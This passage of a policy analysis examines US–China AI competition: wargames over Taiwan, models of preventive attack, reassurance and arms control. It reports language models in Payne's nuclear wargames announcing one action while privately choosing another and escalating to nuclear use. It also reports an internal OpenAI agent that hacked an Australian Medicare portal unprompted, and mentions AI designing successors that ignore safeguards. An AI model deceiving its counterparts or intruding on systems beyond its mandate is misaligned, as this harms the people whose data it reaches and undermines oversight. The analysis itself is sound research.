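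If China had the lead, its commanders might believe that their AI could disable American forces in the western Pacific in the first hours, so they would expect to lose less by invading. A blockade would do little in the short run to keep the United States from catching up, because the United States already has so many chips. But American leaders would see Taiwan as their main source of new chips, so they would place a higher value on defending it. If Taiwan were worth 80 to them instead of 30, they would accept a risk of up to about 7 per cent, close to China's limit of 9 per cent. With such similar limits, both sides might refuse to back down for a long time.

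### What exercises about Taiwan have found

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, held a tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon in October 2025 to test how a war over Taiwan might turn nuclear. The exercise introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a major war set in 2030. The organisers found compelling pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, especially on the American-led coalition defending the island. They thought the two sides could still avoid a large-scale nuclear exchange. The American players' early reluctance to risk escalation ended in conventional defeat.

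The Heritage Foundation then used AI to run simulations. These suggested that limited nuclear use would not automatically escalate, but would fall within what Heritage calls a narrow and fragile "band of optimal instability", where reasons to escalate coexist with restraints. A large lead in AI could make that band even narrower. Limited nuclear war stays limited because each side holds back weapons it could still use, and a state that expects to lose those weapons has less reason to hold them back.

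*Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, led on 21 July 2026. A bipartisan group of members of Congress played the United States in a crisis set in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. According to Defense One (2026), the scenario reflects official warnings that China could delay American deployments by sabotaging the ports, railways and airports that troops depend on. One of the lawmakers, Michael McCaul, said that China was three to five months behind in AI and that this was "not very long".

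Sabotage of this kind creates a difficult choice for the leading state. If cranes stop working at a Californian port, American reinforcements may reach Taiwan too late, even though nobody has fired a shot. Washington could wait for proof that China was responsible, or treat the failure as the start of an invasion.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London used language models for every player, which let him run many more games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. The two states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had a bigger army and 347 warheads.

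In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, so an action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more violent than the model intended. Only that model knew about the accident.

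At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent.

| Share of its games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

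Threats rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had a deadline. All three all-out nuclear wars occurred in games with deadlines. Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. A large AI lead could give a trailing state a similar deadline if its leaders expect the rival to become unbeatable by a particular month. But Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

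GPT-5.2 also lost its open-ended games despite having a stronger nuclear arsenal than its opponents, because they had learned that it would not use its weapons. Fearon's auction predicts this, since a bigger arsenal doesn't help a bidder that everyone expects to drop out.

The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. The state that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a big enough gain won the game. A model could therefore use nuclear weapons, lose much of its army and still win, whereas a real president who lost several cities this way would be unlikely to consider that a victory. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne also found arguments for acting before the balance shifted, but one of Claude's explanations shows that the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

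Other games have produced very different behaviour. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compares a human team with an AI playing the US National Security Council. The humans consistently raised the stakes and signalled that they would confront China, while the AI tried to limit the confrontation. But an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found language models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a US-China crisis. The model, the instructions and the scoring probably affect the results more than any general tendency of AI towards war or peace.

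Games can show how a crisis could go wrong and what information players want when it does, but they can't measure how likely a war is. Three of 21 games ending in all-out nuclear war (14 per cent) is not an estimate of the risk in a real crisis. Small samples also limit what can be concluded about the game itself. If players do the same thing in four runs out of four, the true rate for that game could still be as low as 47 per cent by the usual statistical standard. The results also depend on the crisis and the options that designers choose. The most useful findings are therefore about how players reason, such as why a player misreads a defensive move, because real leaders could make the same mistake for the same reason.

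### An attack that nobody ordered

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises produced a finding of this kind. Players advise the president as members of the National Security Council during an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Each session lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players. Besides Two Moonshots, the series includes Cyber Surprise, in which China gains the advantage.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with current and former officials, its own analysts and outside researchers.

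In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks, which was incompatible with a forceful response against China. They also leaned towards more aggressive action when they didn't know whether further attacks were coming.

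The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, including better protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But these would not settle what to do about China.

A mistaken accusation could push a state past its threshold for striking first. Suppose American leaders in a Taiwan crisis think there is a 10 per cent chance that China is about to attack. After a cyberattack, they think there is a 60 per cent chance that China was responsible, and a 70 per cent chance that China will attack militarily if it was. If China was not responsible, they still put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. Their overall estimate rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, they would wait for better evidence. But if they believed their AI had made a first strike less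 damaging to them, lowering their threshold to 40 per cent, they would strike.

An AI agent has already broken into a government's computers without anyone ordering it to. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament.

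| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an Australian government address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Officials notice the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |

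OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access to the system. Australia is also a close American ally, and the breach caused a political row instead of an international crisis. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

The same intrusion could look much worse to a government that expected an attack. Suppose the agent had been researching Chinese medical spending during the Taiwan crisis and had broken into a Chinese government server. Investigators in Beijing might trace it to the computers of a leading American AI company. They would see that the intruder had tried one agency, moved on to another, run commands without a password, listed files and created a small test file. A military hacker preparing a later attack might do the same. Beijing couldn't see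 the harmless instruction behind the intrusion, because it would be in OpenAI's records.

Chinese officials could call Washington, but that would help only if someone there could explain the intrusion. American officials would deny ordering it whether or not they had. In a crisis, Beijing might need an explanation within hours, but OpenAI's first known record of the Australian breach came almost eight weeks after the event. OpenAI found that breach by reviewing billions of AI runs.

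## How the leading state could reassure or withstand its rival

A trailing state is most dangerous when it thinks it must act before the leader becomes unbeatable. The leading state can try to change that calculation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project:

- make the attack fail, by hardening data centres, concealing them or preparing to recover quickly
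- make it costly, by threatening retaliation
- make it unnecessary, by offering openness, shared technology or other rewards that leave the rival better off at peace

The earlier model of preventive attack gives a rough idea of how much the leader would have to do. In its example, China attacked because it expected to do better in a war, even with losses of 0.2, than in peace.

| What the leader does | How far it must go if it does nothing else |
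|---|---|
| Makes the attack fail | Cut the chance of success from 100 per cent to below about 45 |
| Makes the attack costly | Raise China's losses from 0.2 to above 0.5 |
| Makes the attack unnecessary | Convince China that it will keep more than a third of what is in dispute |

Much smaller steps are enough if the leader combines them. If an attack had a 70 per cent chance of stopping the project and China lost 0.3 by attacking, China would hold back even if it expected to keep only about 4 per cent.

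A state that is far ahead should find it easiest to make attacks fail, because its AI can repair weaknesses in its own software. Retaliation is less reliable, because Mueller points out that an attacker could keep cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations covert, and the leader can't punish a state it can't identify. Reassurance gets harder as the lead grows, because a stronger leader suffers less if it breaks its word (the commitment problem).

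### A promise not to threaten survival

*Demonstrating Restraint*, published by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest in February 2026, examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten another state's existence. Under this promise, the United States could still develop AI and gain such an advantage.

They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that superintelligence has made enormously rich and powerful. The state's intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or because the current ones become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

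A promise is more believable if the leader attaches a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Would it bind an aggressive leader with superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Only if the penalty outweighs the gains from dominance |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI follow rules | No |
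| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the assets are worth more than dominance |

Sunk costs fail to reassure China because an aggressive American government would pay more to prevent a war than a restrained one would. Suppose a war would cost the United States 20, and dominating China is worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 for a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then get to dominate China. The aggressive government would therefore be willing to make any gesture the restrained one would, so China can't tell from the gesture which government it faces.

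Even a sincere promise may not be enough if intentions can change. In the paper's model, China should hold back only if

p ≤ c / V

where p is the chance that a restrained American government later turns aggressive, c is what a war now would cost China, and V is what China would lose if the United States used its advantage. If c is 20 and V is 100, the limit is 20 per cent. A 5 per cent chance each year would reach that limit in a little over four years. The United States will also elect a new president in November 2028, soon after superintelligence arrives in a 2027 scenario.

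The promise is more likely to work if China is unsure about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it against them. The combined chance is 15 per cent, which is below the limit. If the first two figures rose to 80 per cent each, the combined chance would be 32 per cent, and American reassurance would have to lower the last figure from 50 per cent to about 31 to reach the limit. A large and visible lead therefore makes reassurance more necessary and more difficult.

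### Which measures would still bind

*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes measures that the United States could start soon. Diplomats could repeat the promise and find out whether Beijing believes it. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.

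Congress could also take more control over the use of force. Presidents can currently keep some covert operations from most members of Congress indefinitely. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over significant armed conflicts, but only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. An AI-run first strike might meet neither condition, so Patell and Guest recommend drafting such bills carefully.

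These measures would make an American attack slower and more embarrassing, but they wouldn't bind a government determined to use superintelligence. Congress might support the attack. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing, so a sentence about sovereignty protects China only as long as the Americans choose to keep it. Some measures could even alarm Beijing, since new rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that such weapons were coming.

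Patell and Guest also discuss three more speculative mechanisms, which they admit are far outside normal national security policy:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would fire only after an enemy attack, or would switch themselves off on entering a rival's airspace.
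- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger damage to American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

Escrow would work only if the United States kept 86 per cent of its chips abroad, the share China would have to destroy to draw level. If it kept 30 per cent abroad and lost them all, it would still have about five times China's computing power. A state with superintelligence might also seize the chips before anyone could destroy them.

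Active shields and automatic degradation both depend on a machine's judgement of who attacked whom, and each side would have a reason to deceive it. The United States could also build new weapons without the locks, or have its AI design a successor that ignored them. China would have to check for all of this.

The leading state might do better to leave its rival's nuclear deterrent intact, and to let the rival see that it has. China would then have its own means of enforcing an American promise. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept their missile defences too small to stop a large attack. Satellites could detect most violations, and the treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. But a state with superintelligence might be able to do a great deal in six months.

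China would find some of these signals harder to send if it were ahead. It has no independent legislature that could restrain its leader, and its government is more secretive. It could still limit its missile defences or put chips abroad, although it has far fewer chips to spare.

### Strategies for withstanding an attack

Mazarr proposes a strategy of restraint, assurance and resilience, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and on accidents and misuse, and would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including dispersed data centres, stronger cybersecurity and training the public to cope with disruption. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

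He bases this on his expectation that progress will be gradual and uneven, with no single moment that would give either country a chance to dominate. He concedes that this "could all change" if a single, profound threshold appeared and one side faced the possibility of strategic defeat. That is a serious weakness when one state is far ahead, because the strategy relies partly on neither side falling too far behind. A promise not to attack the trailing state's AI would also do little to calm that state, since it mostly fears what the leader's AI will do.

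Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy rests on fewer assumptions about how AI will develop. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter fast-changing military uses of AI by its adversaries. They want the country to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible for its leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They drew on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

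The Rideout strategy is a sensible precaution, but a frightened rival may see growing resilience as a reason to attack while it still can. Suppose American hardening steadily lowers a Chinese attack's chance of success from 70 per cent to 30 per cent over 12 months. With the figures used above, China stops wanting to attack once the chance falls below about 45 per cent, after seven and a half months. Chinese leaders who know this have a reason to strike before then. New military capabilities could add to their fear, because a defence against Chinese missiles would also protect the United States after an American first strike. The United States therefore has a strong reason to build resilience before it gets far ahead. Other policies would have to address most of the danger of losing control of AI, since the strategy does not restrict the pace of development.

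Rideout may be even more valuable to the state that is behind. If American leaders were confident that their country could survive a Chinese lead in AI, they would have much less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. The same would be true of Chinese leaders facing an American lead. A leading state that wanted to avoid war might therefore let its rival strengthen its defences, even though that would reduce its own power.

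### When racing is rational

Reassurance is easier if both states have reasons of their own to slow down. Game theorists have tried to work out when they would.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equal countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

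(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 2.4. If c is 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 3, they are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and caution is stable as long as each expects the other to be cautious.

Repeated play can help countries cooperate. In another version of the model, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives and earn smaller benefits in the meantime. Suppose c is 2 and each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable if it brings at least 0.04 more in interim benefits per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 0.4. Cooperation is therefore harder when both governments think AGI is close, as they would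 around 2027.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. He starts with a game in which the United States and China would achieve the most growth by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of dangerous AI becomes possible when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND papers, shared danger can favour cooperation, but the papers differ on whether repeated play does.

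### How a larger gap changes the result

Abraham and her co-authors assume that the countries are equal, so their model can't show what happens when one is far ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for one state to be ahead. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but is less likely to. If a racing state gets there first, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both.

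The choice depends mainly on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win. The model produces four possible worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Trust:** both pause if each expects the other to, but otherwise both race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the trailing state races.
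- **Preemption:** both race.

Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). The table compares two equal states with a pair in which one leads by 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both choose the same policy. The figures are for the trailing state, or for either state when the two are equal.

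| | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause | 50% | 12% |
| Chance of winning if it races while the other pauses | 82% | 38% |
| Value of pausing while the other pauses | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Value of racing while the other pauses | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| World | Trust | Subversion |

Equal states can agree to pause and have no reason to cheat. With the larger gap, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The trailing state races because caution would leave it almost no chance of winning. It then has about a 6 per cent chance of winning and causing a catastrophe. It would pause only if it thought a catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times for equal states.

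This is encouraging for a leader that wants to slow down, but it also shows that the leader's restraint alone won't stop the race. The model leaves out the trailing state's other choices, such as sabotaging or bombing the leader's project. China might also fear that an American pause was a cover for secret work. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, which would favour a moratorium. Their evidence is mostly expert letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, which is weak evidence of what leaders would give up.

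### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that even an enormous danger may not stop a race. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A catastrophe would subtract 100 from each state's payoff, and deploying the AI subtracts 1 from the payoff of the state that does it. Safe AI is worth 10 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. A state that deploys first has an expected payoff of 8 − 20 − 1 = −13. If it waits and its rival deploys the same kind of AI, its expected payoff is −20, so it loses less by deploying first, even though both results are terrible.

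The danger lowers a state's payoff by 20 whether or not it deploys, so it does not affect the choice. In this example, each state will deploy if safe AI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment yields a net gain only if it is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit would stay at 1.25 and the upper one would rise to about 251, so a greater danger makes the region larger. The danger can even encourage racing if each government thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's.

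The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Roussel and his co-authors instead assume that a pause can reduce the danger, because a cautious state might still win. Their assumption seems more realistic when the leader is far ahead, since nobody else is about to deploy. Tan reaches a similar conclusion when he considers inspections. If the leader can confirm that its rival is far behind, it has time to wait. But a trailing state that learns the leader is almost finished may rush out an unsafe system.

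### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the two governments were discussing these dangers but had published no agreement that would limit a bid for superintelligence. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China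 leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The accounts are compatible but describe different commitments. Bessent's version covers military decisions, while China's could cover all AI. Neither would do much to reassure a state far behind, since a human president could still decide to use superintelligence against it.

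The incident channel could be more useful in a crisis, for example if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese government computer. But the US government can explain only the incidents it knows about, so it would probably have to require AI companies to report them much faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach.

### Sharing the benefits and checking the promises

The leading state could also offer its rival a share of the benefits. In Roussel and his co-authors' model, sharing reduces the winner's advantage. In the unequal example, the trailing state would pause if it could count on slightly more than a third of what a safe winner gets. Tan's model requires more: with the figures used above, each state would have to expect about 49 per cent of the benefits if it came second for both to wait until deployment was worth their combined risk.

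Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, a treaty to redistribute the profits from AGI after someone develops it. China would have to trust the United States to keep paying when China could no longer make it pay. China would find it more convincing to receive benefits early that it could keep, such as medical discoveries, better software defences or data centres on Chinese soil. But data centres could also help China catch up, and stronger defences would make it harder to coerce. An American government might refuse for those reasons, even though the same effects would make the offer reassuring to China.

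Any serious agreement would need inspections. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, China would have to check both that the AI systems it knew about were unable or unwilling to help attack it and that there were no powerful systems it did not know about. To check the known systems, inspectors would need close access to American models, and that access could also help them copy the models. To rule out secret systems, they would have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

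In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why ordinary arms control suits AI poorly. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or digital watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. The cartel could help with drones and other fielded weapons, but it would help less with superintelligence, because a civilian research model might design a weapon without becoming part of a military system.

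A large gap also makes equal inspection rules unfair. Suppose inspectors could miss 5 per cent of each country's computing power. With a seven-to-one lead, the United States could hide the equivalent of about a third of China's computing power, while China could hide less than 1 per cent of America's. China would therefore need much stricter checks on the United States than the United States would need on China. Those checks would also have to be frequent if AI had made American research much faster.
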